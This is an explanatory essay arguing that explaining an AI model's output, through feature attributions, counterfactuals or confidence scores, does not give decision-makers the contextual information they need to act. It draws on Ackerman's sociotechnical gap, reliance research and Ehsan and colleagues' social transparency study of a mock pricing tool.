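# The sociotechnical gap in explainable AI: why explaining a model is not enough to make its recommendations actionable

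## What a model explanation tells the person who must act

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of these methods deal with machine learning models, programs that learn statistical patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Many such models are called black boxes because they are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) traces the rise of XAI to this problem. The paper defines XAI methods as ones that give a model's stakeholders some insight into its results, in words or pictures they can understand.

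Often the model only advises. A doctor may disagree with a suggested dose, or a judge with a risk score. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making, which *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes as the AI making a recommendation and a human making the final decision. An AI recommendation is an output that proposes an answer or action, which a person can accept, change or reject. A model explanation is an account of how the model produced that output.

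Critics of XAI argue that even a perfect explanation of this kind doesn't give decision-makers all the information they need. They may also need to know where the data came from, what the system cannot do, how colleagues handled similar recommendations and who is responsible for mistakes. The objection draws on what the computer scientist Mark Ackerman called the sociotechnical gap, the divide between what a system must support socially and what it can support technically. The field was slow to address the social side of the problem. Gerlings and colleagues reviewed 64 papers, mostly from 2016 to 2020, and found few technical ones that considered it.

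### One price, explained

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a company gives its sales staff a pricing tool. A client's contract is up for renewal, and the tool recommends a price of $100 per licence. Underneath, the seller finds this breakdown:

| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 |
| Client's past budget | +15 |
| Contract length | +10 |
| Order volume | −5 |
| Recommended price | 100 |

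The breakdown is a feature attribution, a model explanation that assigns each input (or "feature") a share of the output. It follows the pattern of SHAP, a method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). The baseline is the prediction expected without knowing any of the inputs, and the contributions make up the difference between it and the actual output (80 + 15 + 10 − 5 = 100). SHAP finds each contribution by adding the inputs one at a time and recording how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The order can affect the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of contributions of this additive form meets three conditions: the baseline and contributions add up to the output, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes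 so that the input's effect grows or stays the same.

The seller learns from this that the past budget pushed the price up most. If the seller knows that someone mistyped that budget, they have reason to doubt the $15 price.

But the numbers depend on choices that the seller does not see. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and the baseline is the easiest one to grasp. If the tool compared this client with large corporate clients, for whom it recommends $95 on average, the same $100 would leave only $5 to divide among the inputs, and the past budget might account for very little of it. Inputs can also be correlated. Clients with big budgets may also sign long contracts, so the method needs a rule for what it means to "not know" one of the two, and different rules give different shares. Sarpong and Commey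 cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against a causal reading, because the +15 describes how the model's output relates to a reference group and is not evidence that this client will pay $15 more because its budget used to be large.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the output if all other inputs had stayed the same. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Assuming the pricing tool simply adds up its inputs, one counterfactual would be: "If the client had ordered an average volume,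 the recommended price would have been $105."

Wachter and colleagues had in mind a rejected applicant who wants grounds to contest the decision or advice on what to change. The seller, however, wants to know whether $100 is a good price. A counterfactual shows how to get a different number from the tool, and nobody at the company can change the client's past budget. It also describes only what the system relies on, which Wachter and colleagues explicitly say need not match reality.

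Many tools add a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. A score of 80% is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 outputs with that score are right. Users cannot easily check this. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that 76% of participants who had help judging calibration recognised that an AI's scores were too low, significantly more than among those without help. Similar help made participants trust an overconfident AI less. Even a well-calibrated score describes many similar cases, and a seller with private knowledge of the client may have good reason to think this case is different.

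### Models that people can read directly

All of this assumes a model that needs a separate explanation. Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules or a formula with a handful of weights. A post hoc explanation, meaning one produced afterwards, is usually a simpler approximation of a model that nobody can read.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining a model with a second model that approximates it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model reached them. For example, criminal history and age correlate with race in American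 data, so an approximation of a model that predicts re-arrest might cite race even if the model never uses race as an input.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts equally well. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a transparent model, they would see the omission. Transparency would also help with the pricing tool, because a seller who could read the whole formula would see that it leaves out the client's current spending rules, but the formula would still not supply those rules.

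Researchers disagree about whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for well-structured data, while *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the literature as still divided. The answer seems to vary with the task, and more readable methods are available than in 2018. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 real datasets and found a predictable ranking when the task was to predict a number, such as a price. The methods that optimized most heavily for a small model took much longer to train. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to help fit a new linear rule for each case, which somewhat blurs the distinction between readable and opaque models.

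Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also explain their own outputs in fluent prose. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call these self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful", because they convince readers but may not reflect what drove the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. In its experiments, other models used a model's self-explanations to predict what it would do, and for the best-performing models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations therefore carry information about the model. But because the predictors were also AI models, the result does not establish how much the same text would help a seller or a doctor.

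### What the seller still does not know

In the renewal example, the seller knows which inputs moved the price and by how much, but the past-budget figure may be two years old. The client may have frozen its spending last week, which someone knows from an email but no database records. A colleague may have quoted a similar client the recommended price, failed to justify it and settled for $85. The seller may also not know who is allowed to override the recommended $100, or who takes the blame if the deal falls through.

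A better attribution method would not fill these gaps, because an attribution only divides the model's output among the inputs it received. Filling them requires contextual information, which comes from outside the model's computation and covers data sources, known limits, colleagues' decisions, roles and responsibility.

Such information is worth having because the seller could act on it. If the budget figure is stale, the seller can ask for a new one; if a manager can approve $85, the seller can call the manager. This is usually called actionability, the degree to which information lets a person take an informed step in response to an AI output. Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, observed that XAI researchers assume explanations help people act but mostly evaluate them on technical measures. They read 30 XAI survey papers closely, kept 11, sorted the information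 covered in those 11 into ten categories, and matched each category with the actions a user could take in response.

Mansi and Riedl define action broadly to cover changes of mind, such as deciding to stop trusting a tool; interactions with the interface, such as requesting more detail; and steps outside the system, such as asking another person for help. They concede that including changes of mind is debatable, but argue that these changes shape everything the user does next. Across the literature, they found only seven distinct interactions with the interface and six distinct steps outside the system.

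Nearly every survey in the review covered how the model works, why it treated an individual case as it did, how cases compare and whether the model is fair. About half covered the model's performance or the environment its inputs come from, which would include the age of the seller's data. No more than two mentioned responsibility for the model, its wider implications, knowledge from outside the input data, or the assumptions the system makes about its users. Most of what the seller lacks falls in this last group. Because the review only counts the topics mentioned in a small set of surveys, it can identify a gap in the research but cannot show that filling it would improve anyone's decisions.

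Researchers who study the insides of models have recently begun to use the word "actionable" too, but with other people in mind. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) defines an insight about a model as actionable if it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The paper counts doctors and policymakers among those who act, but many of its examples are of developers who edit or retrain a model. A finding can be highly actionable for the engineer who maintains the pricing tool and useless to the seller, who cannot retrain the model and has a client waiting. The paper also asks for evidence that the proposed action works, a requirement that applies equally to contextual information.

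### Use, trust and decision quality

Suppose the company adds all the missing information and more of the sales staff start using the tool. Engagement, the share of intended users who use a system, has then increased. Companies can measure engagement easily, but it can be a misleading sign of success, as a second invented example shows.

Two users each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right decision, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong decision.

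| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 75 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 | 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 | 15 |
| Times the user follows the tool | 90 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 85 |

B makes five more correct decisions than A, who is right 80 times, the same as someone who accepts every recommendation without looking. Measuring engagement would miss this difference because both use the tool, and counting accepted recommendations would make A look like the better customer.

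Decision quality is how often, or by how much, the final human decision is right by an independent standard. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, which A does in 15 of 20 such cases and B does in 5. B's caution also leads B to reject ten good recommendations, twice as many as A. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones, which neither user does every time.

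This result depends heavily on the assumption about rejections, because a seller who spots a bad price does not necessarily know a good one. If users who reject a wrong recommendation find the right answer only half the time, A and B tie at 77.5 correct decisions on average. Below that rate, A does better.

The example follows from a general relation between reliance and decision accuracy, worked out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), which defines reliance as the proportion of recommendations people follow. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, decision accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow. By the same reasoning, A, who follows the tool 90 times, could have made anywhere from 70 to 90 correct decisions, and B anywhere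 from 55 to 95. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore splits the loss into a part caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and a part caused by failing to tell good cases from bad.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. An employee may distrust a tool and still have to use it. What people say about their reliance is also a weak guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which stated reliance correlated at 0.425 with actually following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

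Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that used objective data to measure appropriate reliance, and found no agreed way of measuring it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. About half followed a stricter approach that considers what the person would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that, under this approach, the AI helped if a user switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, and did harm if the user switched from a right answer to wrong advice. When the user's first answer already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the user relied on it. For example, if a seller had $100 in mind before opening the tool and the tool recommends $100, the log still records an accepted recommendation.

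These experiments differ from the seller's situation. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI. Most involved classification tasks with a known correct answer, which a price rarely has. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026), which catalogues user actions based on interviews with doctors and teachers, distinguishes the AI's output, the user's decision and the outcome. For example, the AI recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg, and the patient's pain eases or does not. This sequence is harder to judge in sales, because if the client signs at $100, the company still does not know whether the client would have signed at $110.

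## The theoretical argument for a gap

The idea of a sociotechnical gap is older than XAI and comes from computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which studies how groups use computers to work together. In *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*, Ackerman (2000) argued that nobody knew how to build systems that fully support the way people live and work together. In a later talk, *Why Social Computing Is So Hard*, Ackerman described the gap as the difference between a system that works technically and one that is socially workable.

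The argument rests on about a decade of CSCW findings. People adjust what they tell others to suit the person and the moment. Roles at work are informal and change, and much office work consists of handling exceptions. Software, by contrast, usually requires someone to define the roles, categories and rules in advance.

### Ackerman's privacy example

The Platform for Privacy Preferences Project (P3P) was an attempt by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, to let browsers handle privacy on a user's behalf. A website would declare its privacy practices in a machine-readable form, and the browser would compare them with preferences the user had set. The browser would proceed if they matched, and otherwise could warn the user or leave the site. The designers also wanted browsers to hand over personal data automatically after a match, but they left this out of the first version,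 partly because nobody was confident of doing it well.

The first difficulty is setting the preferences, because people decide what to share separately for each recipient and each piece of information. Someone with 50 contacts and 20 personal details would face 1,000 choices, and more if the answers depend on the situation. Grouping the recipients reduces the number of choices but makes exceptions harder. Ackerman might hide a home phone number from all students and show it to colleagues, but want to give it to one honours student who needs a consultation. In ordinary life people make such exceptions almost without thinking, whereas P3P users would have to notice that the category was wrong and then change it.

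Ackerman saw three shortcomings here. Systems lack nuance, because they draw coarser distinctions than people do and don't have the background knowledge behind the finer ones. They lack social flexibility, because users must switch explicitly between roles they normally slip in and out of. They also leave too little room for ambiguity. Someone talking to a colleague who is also a friend need not decide whether they are addressing the colleague or the friend, but someone using a menu has to choose one.

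Ackerman could not rule out that better technology, such as machine learning or neural networks, might close the gap. But computer scientists had been trying for at least 20 years, so he recommended treating the gap as lasting until someone proved otherwise. This is now the most dated part of the argument. A current language model can follow an instruction such as "give students my number only if it's urgent", which P3P had no good way to express. A model with access to the sales team's email could also find out that a client had frozen its spending, but not if the client mentioned the freeze on the phone and nobody wrote it down. Access to email also does not determine who is responsible for a lost contract.

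Ackerman proposed two kinds of response. One kind, palliatives, relieves the effects of the gap without closing it. Participatory design, for example, brings future users into a project early enough to block harmful features, and the Scandinavian approach to system design requires trade unions to take part. Teaching programmers what computers cannot support is another palliative.

A first-order approximation is a workable partial solution with known trade-offs. Email is one, because it works even though it leaves out many social cues. Another is a blurred video link, which shows that a colleague is in the room but not what they are doing. Ackerman's proposal for P3P was a set of "privacy critics", small programs that warn the user but never act. One might look up complaints about a website, and another might detect that a site is requesting a combination of details that would identify the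 user. Users could ignore the critics or switch them off.

An AI recommendation that a person is free to reject is the same kind of approximation. But Ackerman required that users be able to judge the quality of such advice. XAI is meant to make this possible, and the dispute is about whether explaining the model is enough.

### From cooperative work to XAI

Ackerman's paper is not about explanations, so applying it to XAI takes a further argument. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, credit Ehsan and co-workers with making the connection, in a paper that also proposes a framework for addressing the gap. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

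1. An explanation answers a why-question that a particular person asks.
2. An AI system in use includes people and organisations as well as a model.
3. Some of the answers this person needs therefore lie outside the model.
4. So explaining the model alone cannot suffice.

The idea that explanations answer why-questions has the most research behind it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things. It distinguishes the answer itself from the cognitive process of finding causes and the social process of communicating them to someone else. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They expect only one or two causes, and a good explainer chooses these with the listener's beliefs in mind. A seller who asks "Why $100 rather than last year's $90?" therefore needs a different answer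 from one who asks "Why $100 when my colleague closed at $85?"

Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider rather than a beetle, and the program points to the eight legs. Asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled spiders. When the user asks why the animal couldn't be an octopus, the program answers that it only classifies arthropods. The follow-up questions move from the picture to data provenance (the record of where data came from and what people did to them) and the system's limits. Miller invented the dialogue, so it shows how naturally such questions can arise, but not how often they do.

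In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) built a research programme around the listener's role. They ask "explainable to whom?" because an engineer working on a self-driving car and a passenger riding in it have different needs. Their approach, human-centred XAI, starts from the person's values, relationships and social setting rather than from the algorithm. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that designers start with who needs the explanation, what they need explained and how to deliver it.

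Ehsan and Riedl's case study supports the claim about individuals better than the claim about organisations. They trained a program to explain the moves of an AI that played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The training data were more than 2,000 explanations that sixty people gave of their own moves. One version of the program used only the 7×7 window around the frog that the AI used, while another used the whole screen. Participants tended to prefer detailed explanations, which the whole-screen version was meant to produce, although that version could mention things the AI had not used. An explanation can therefore satisfy people without accurately describing the model. But the participants only watched videos of a game, with no colleagues to consult and no decision to answer for.

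The fullest argument for taking the wider view of the system comes from research on fairness. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) discuss risk scores that help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. A developer may guarantee that certain score thresholds will keep racial disparity in treatment below a set level. If judges follow the score only in some cases, the guarantee can fail even though the model has not changed. Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap and describe four other traps that designers fall into when they leave out social context. The right-hand column applies each trap to the invented pricing tool.

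| Trap | What designers overlook | Pricing example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | People whose choices shape the outcome | The breakdown explains $100, but the client sees whatever price the seller quotes |
| Portability | Differences between one social setting and another | New sellers receive an explanation designed for analysts |
| Formalism | Parts of a social concept that mathematics cannot capture | The company considers a price "explained" once the contributions add up |
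| Ripple effect | Changes in behaviour that follow the technology | Sellers stop asking colleagues because the screen already gives reasons |
| Solutionism | The option of not using technology | A call to the client would answer the question |

The argument carries over to XAI only in part. On this view, fairness is a property of the whole court, but the faithfulness of a feature attribution depends only on the attribution and the model, so a researcher can check it without involving sellers. Whether the attribution helps someone set a good price, however, depends on the seller and the company. Selbst and colleagues also admit that a frame that included everybody would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend including at least one technical and one social element, which leaves designers to decide whether the seller, the manager or the client matters most.

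The inference in the third step is the weakest part of the argument. A system can involve many people without its user needing to know anything about them, just as a driver can follow a navigation app without knowing who drew the maps. The argument needs the further premise that people who act on recommendations have questions about the data, their colleagues or the organisation, and that the answers affect what they should do. Interviews can establish that people have these questions, as in the research behind social transparency, the practice of showing users how other people dealt with an AI's recommendations. Establishing that the answers help requires a study of decisions.

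The claim that an explanation "cannot suffice" must also specify a purpose. An attribution may fully explain why the tool printed $100 but leave open whether the seller should quote that price. Read this way, the conclusion does not imply that adding context will help, since the seller may have no time to read it or no authority to act on it. It also does not imply that the seller needs the attribution at all. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) applies Ackerman's gap to clinical decision support tools and similarly cautions that adding XAI might not always bridge the gap any better than leaving it out.

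### Better explanations of the model

Users may lack useful information simply because current explanations are bad. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collects plenty of evidence that they are. In one example, taken from Rudin, a method gave almost the same explanation for labelling a photo of a dog "husky" as for labelling it "flute". In another, some methods still produced similar-looking explanations after researchers scrambled a model's parameters. A company whose sellers see explanations like these should probably fix them before adding notes from colleagues.

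Supporters of readable models can also argue that if the client's spending freeze matters, the company can record it and make it an input. The freeze then appears in the breakdown as, say, −$12, and the gap has closed for that fact.

This works for facts that come up often and that someone records. It works less well for exceptions, which CSCW researchers found to be a normal part of office work. Some questions also remain after the model has produced its output. Afroogh and colleagues describe radiologists who have found a breast lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A high-quality heat map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the model, only highlights the lesion they have already seen. A better explanation might help by showing why the lesion looks malignant, but it would not show whether the model had been tested on patients like this one.

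*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) proposes evaluating the technical correctness of an explanation separately from the social effectiveness of its delivery. Both matter, because putting a false explanation of the model in accurate context does not make it true.

### Context as training and documentation

Another objection is that this uses the word "explanation" too broadly. Miller restricts explainable AI to revealing the causes of a decision and excludes non-causal explanations, such as accounts of what someone meant by a remark. By that standard, naming the manager who can approve a discount does not explain the recommended price. Organisations already put such information in manuals, training courses and escalation policies. If every useful fact counts as an explanation, researchers can no longer say what XAI is or test whether it works.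 Afroogh and colleagues complain that the field already lacks agreed definitions.

The point about the word is good, but the gap thesis does not depend on the word. The thesis is only that people need some information that a model explanation does not contain, whatever that information is called. This is why it helps to keep "contextual information" as a separate term.

The claim that documentation already covers the need is harder to accept as it stands. Sellers can learn from a manual that budget figures are sometimes out of date, but not that this client's figure is two years old or that a colleague failed to justify the same price last month. Ackerman counted education among the palliatives, and training can cover general facts, such as who may override the tool. It would take empirical research, rather than theory, to show whether sellers remember those facts when a client is waiting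 and whether an on-screen reminder works any better.

### Validation instead of explanation

People rely on many things they do not understand. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have used safely for decades. Clinical trials justify its use, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Afroogh and colleagues would treat AI the same way, with experts verifying and certifying its performance instead of explaining its workings to users. They also cite experiments in which explanations increased overreliance.

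Recent results make this case much stronger. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

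With a difference this large, human review can easily do harm. Even if a physician reviewing 100 of the AI's diagnoses on the hard cases spotted all 17 errors, replacing 36% of them with the right diagnosis would correct only about six. Wrongly rejecting seven of the 83 correct diagnoses would more than cancel that gain. An explanation that makes physicians slightly too willing to override the AI could therefore add more errors than it removes.

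But a success rate of 83% is contextual information. It describes how the system performed on certain cases, not how the model computed its answers, and a hospital has to know which cases those were before it can use the figure. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) proposes judging an evaluation's realism by how closely the test resembles the setting of use and whether it measures what people there need. The Microsoft study is strong evidence about diagnosis, but a physician on a ward must also choose a treatment, perhaps for a patient who has refused one of the tests, and answer for that choice.

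Keenan and Sokol draw a comparison with blood tests. Doctors do not normally question the results, because the manufacturer, the certifying body and the technician who inspects the machine take responsibility for the uncertainty. Nobody needs an explanation of how the machine works, but people do need to know what it is certified for and who checks it. Validation can therefore replace a model explanation more easily than it can replace contextual information.

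However, it does narrow the gap thesis. Much of the contextual information should go to the people who certify and monitor the system, rather than to the treating physician, when the task is well defined, the right answer becomes known, and the AI clearly outperforms its users. Pricing is different because a company has no comparable success rate to report.

### Whether reform can rescue XAI

Afroogh and colleagues also reject human-centred reform. They argue that XAI rests on a paradox. Suppose M₁ is a black box and M₂ is a simpler model that explains it. If M₂ is complete and faithful, M₁ was never a black box and M₂ is unnecessary. If M₂ is incomplete, its relation to M₁ remains opaque, so a third model, M₃, is needed to explain that relation. The same problem then arises for M₃, and so on. On this view, human-centred reforms leave the underlying problem unsolved, and experts who approve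 an unfaithful explanation give it authority without making it faithful.

The infinite series follows only if nobody can use a partial explanation until another model has explained it, but a test may be enough. A developer could run both models on 10,000 cases, find that they agree on, say, 94%, and report the kinds of case in which they differ. The report would make some of the trade-offs known, as Ackerman requires of first-order approximations. It would not show a user which individual explanation is wrong, which was Rudin's complaint, or prove that the two models reach their outputs in the same way.

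The paradox also concerns only models that serve as proxies for other models. Afroogh and colleagues limit their analysis to post hoc explanations of complex models, with users' trust as the main goal, and explicitly set aside broader human-centred conceptions of XAI. So even if the paradox holds, it does not apply to contextual information such as a note giving the age of the budget figure, which is not a proxy for anything.

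Their alternative has much in common with what the reformers want. It includes expert feedback during development, certification under documented conditions, audit trails and interfaces for particular groups of users. They describe their critique as aligned with the sociotechnical gap. The remaining practical disagreement is whether end users should see post hoc model explanations at all, which experiments can help settle.

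### Luhmann and the recurring gap

Ackerman left open the possibility that someone would eventually close the gap. Keenan and Sokol give a theoretical reason to expect it to keep reopening. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists of communication, not of people. Modern societies have specialised systems of communication, such as law, science and medicine. Each processes information by its own criteria, for example legality in law and truth in science. Information never passes unchanged from one system to another, a property that Luhmann called operational closure. The systems can still be linked, as when a contract connects legal communication about obligations with economic communication about payments.

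Applied to XAI, the theory divides an explanation into information, utterance and understanding. The explainer selects information about the model and presents it in a form such as a chart or a sentence, which Luhmann called the utterance. Understanding depends on the system that receives the utterance. The sales team might treat a contribution of +$15 for the client's past budget as a negotiating point, while the legal department might see it as a sign that the company charges clients what they can afford, and a clearer chart would not make them agree.

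Keenan and Sokol therefore recast Ackerman's gap as the distinction between social and technical systems. Designers adapt a tool to an organisation, the organisation changes in response, and new questions follow. If the pricing tool starts to show what colleagues charged and why, managers may use these records to assess staff. Sellers may then write more guarded reasons, making the notes less useful. Ackerman reported a similar pattern from CSCW research, in which people learn from one another's visible work, but visibility can also make them share less because it exposes them to criticism.

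The theory is weak evidence for the gap because its terms fit almost any outcome. It can describe a successful explanation as systems forming a link and a failed one as systems remaining closed. Keenan and Sokol themselves call the theory highly abstract. It does suggest one testable prediction, that people's information needs will change after a tool arrives. It would count against this prediction if a list of needs from before the launch still covered users' questions several years later in an organisation that relied heavily on the tool.

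### What would count against the gap thesis

The modest form of the gap thesis is that some decisions require contextual information that no explanation of the model contains. Interviews alone cannot refute this, because people may ask for information that does not help them and fail to ask for information that would.

An experiment in real workplaces could provide much stronger evidence against the thesis. One group would receive recommendations with a faithful, readable explanation of the model. Another would receive the same plus accurate information about the data, the system's limits, colleagues' decisions and who is responsible. Some cases would involve context that ought to matter, such as an out-of-date budget, and the researchers would score the final decisions by an independent standard. If the second group noticed and understood the extra information but decided no better, and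 this happened across several kinds of work, there would be strong reason to doubt the thesis.

The researchers would have to define in advance what counts as "noticed and understood". Otherwise, defenders of the thesis could blame the interface for any disappointing result. A disappointing result in one job would be evidence only against the type of information tested there.

Ackerman's expectation that the gap will last is a separate claim. A system would undermine it by gathering the relevant context by itself and making decisions that informed people could not improve, in work where exceptions are common and several people share responsibility.

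## Interviews: what people ask for before acting on a recommendation

Researchers have interviewed doctors, teachers, sellers and others to find out whether their questions go beyond the model. Many of these studies use scenario-based design, in which researchers show people a mock-up of an imaginary tool and ask them to think aloud about using it. This lets a doctor say what they would want to know about a recommended dose without knowing what a "parameter" is.

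### Questions that reach designers

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) reviewed existing XAI methods and matched each one with the user questions it could answer. A feature attribution, for example, answers "Why this output?" This gave them six categories of questions, and they added three more on the training data, the output and the system's performance. They called the list the XAI Question Bank and went through it with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, asking which questions users of their products raised.

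The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24, about 14% of the total, included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and how other people have fared with it. Liao and her co-authors suggested that a system might answer questions about other people's experiences with "social explanations".

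The gap is larger than 14 per cent, because the 124 questions counted as "covered" include some that no feature attribution answers, such as where the training data came from, how large the sample was and whether it left anyone out.

However, the designers often ranked "Why?" at the top, so users evidently do want model explanations. One designer of a supply-chain tool said that users need to know why it predicts a late delivery, because they can't do anything about the weather but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call. In that case, the model explanation is itself actionable. A designer of a clinical tool disagreed, saying that doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with "everything that happens around that decision".

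This evidence is second-hand because the designers were speaking for their users. They also all worked for one company. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), turned the question bank into a procedure in which designers collect users' questions, choose XAI techniques to match them, and evaluate the result against the same questions.

### Where the 4W came from

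*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) took up the idea of learning from other users. It introduced social transparency to XAI, borrowing the term from earlier research on online collaboration. The team ran four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, all of whom used AI systems or had a stake in them. Participants read scenarios from cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales in which someone wonders whether to accept a recommendation. They then sketched screens and discussed what they would want to know about the tool's other users.

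They settled on who did what with the AI, when, and why, and named these four elements the 4W. The "why" became a free-text comment because participants wanted to keep the nuances of a decision.

The workshops are a good guide to how a tool might present colleagues' decisions. But because the researchers asked specifically about other users, the answers don't show whether people would have preferred other information, such as the age of the data.

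### Twenty-nine people set a price

The main study consisted of interviews with 29 people from six companies. Eight were sellers according to the paper's text, or nine according to its participant list. Most of the others were designers, data scientists and analysts in cybersecurity or healthcare.

Each participant played a salesperson quoting a software price to a client. The mock-up recommended a price of $100 and listed the factors behind it, such as the cost price and sales quotas. The participant named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The interviewer then revealed how many teammates had received the recommendation and how many had sold at that price, and then the records of three colleagues, one at a time. Each record gave the colleague's name, photo and job title, whether they had accepted the AI's price, whether the sale went through, a comment and a date. In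 one record, Jess, a director, had gone below cost price to keep a customer. Participants then gave a second price and confidence rating.

| | Before the colleagues' records | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.7 | $73.8 |
| Standard deviation of price | $57.2 | $15.8 |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Standard deviation of confidence | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Twenty-six of the 29 lowered their price, and 24 became more confident.

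These changes are big, but it is hard to say what caused them or whether they were improvements. The researchers wrote the colleagues' comments themselves, and comments from three colleagues who had insisted on $130 and got it would presumably have pushed prices up. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how much participants would have changed their answers if the interviewer had shown them irrelevant notes or just asked the question twice.

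There was also no correct price. The mean price fell by exactly a third, so a seller would have to win one and a half times as many deals to bring in the same revenue (for example, 60 out of 100 instead of 40), and more than that to make the same profit if each sale has a cost. Because the client was fictional, we can't know whether the lower price would have won that many deals.

The standard deviation of people's answers about the price fell by almost three-quarters, so answers that had varied widely ended up fairly close together. This could have happened because the records taught people something useful about pricing or because they were all following the director, and either could also explain their higher confidence. Ehsan and colleagues say they did not design the study to measure an effect, and they describe its findings as formative rather than evaluative.

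### Three levels of context

Participants' reasons are more informative than their prices. Ehsan and colleagues sort what people learned from the records into three levels of context.

The technological level is the AI's track record, meaning what it recommended to colleagues and what they did about it. One designer called this record a reality check and came away trusting the AI less but their own decision more. The rise in confidence in the table therefore doesn't mean that people trusted the AI more.

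At the level of the decision, participants valued what the paper calls "crew knowledge", the informal know-how that people pick up on the job, such as a client's quirks. From it they learned about factors missing from the model's inputs and got past cases to compare with the new one. At least some participants reasoned from the records instead of just copying them. One seller, for example, noted that an earlier customer had paid less in different circumstances, and argued that the current customer was growing and should pay closer to the more profitable price.

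The records also helped protect people from blame. Most participants' employers required them to use AI systems, and rejecting a recommendation could mean a time-consuming report. A security analyst said that knowing of even one colleague who had done something similar "distributes the risk". Sharing the blame does not necessarily lead to better decisions, though, because it makes good recommendations easier to reject as well as bad ones.

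The organisational level covers what the company values, what it tolerates and who knows what. Several participants took Jess's discount as a sign that they could offer one too, or that the company cared about keeping customers. Others said they would phone one of the colleagues to find out more.

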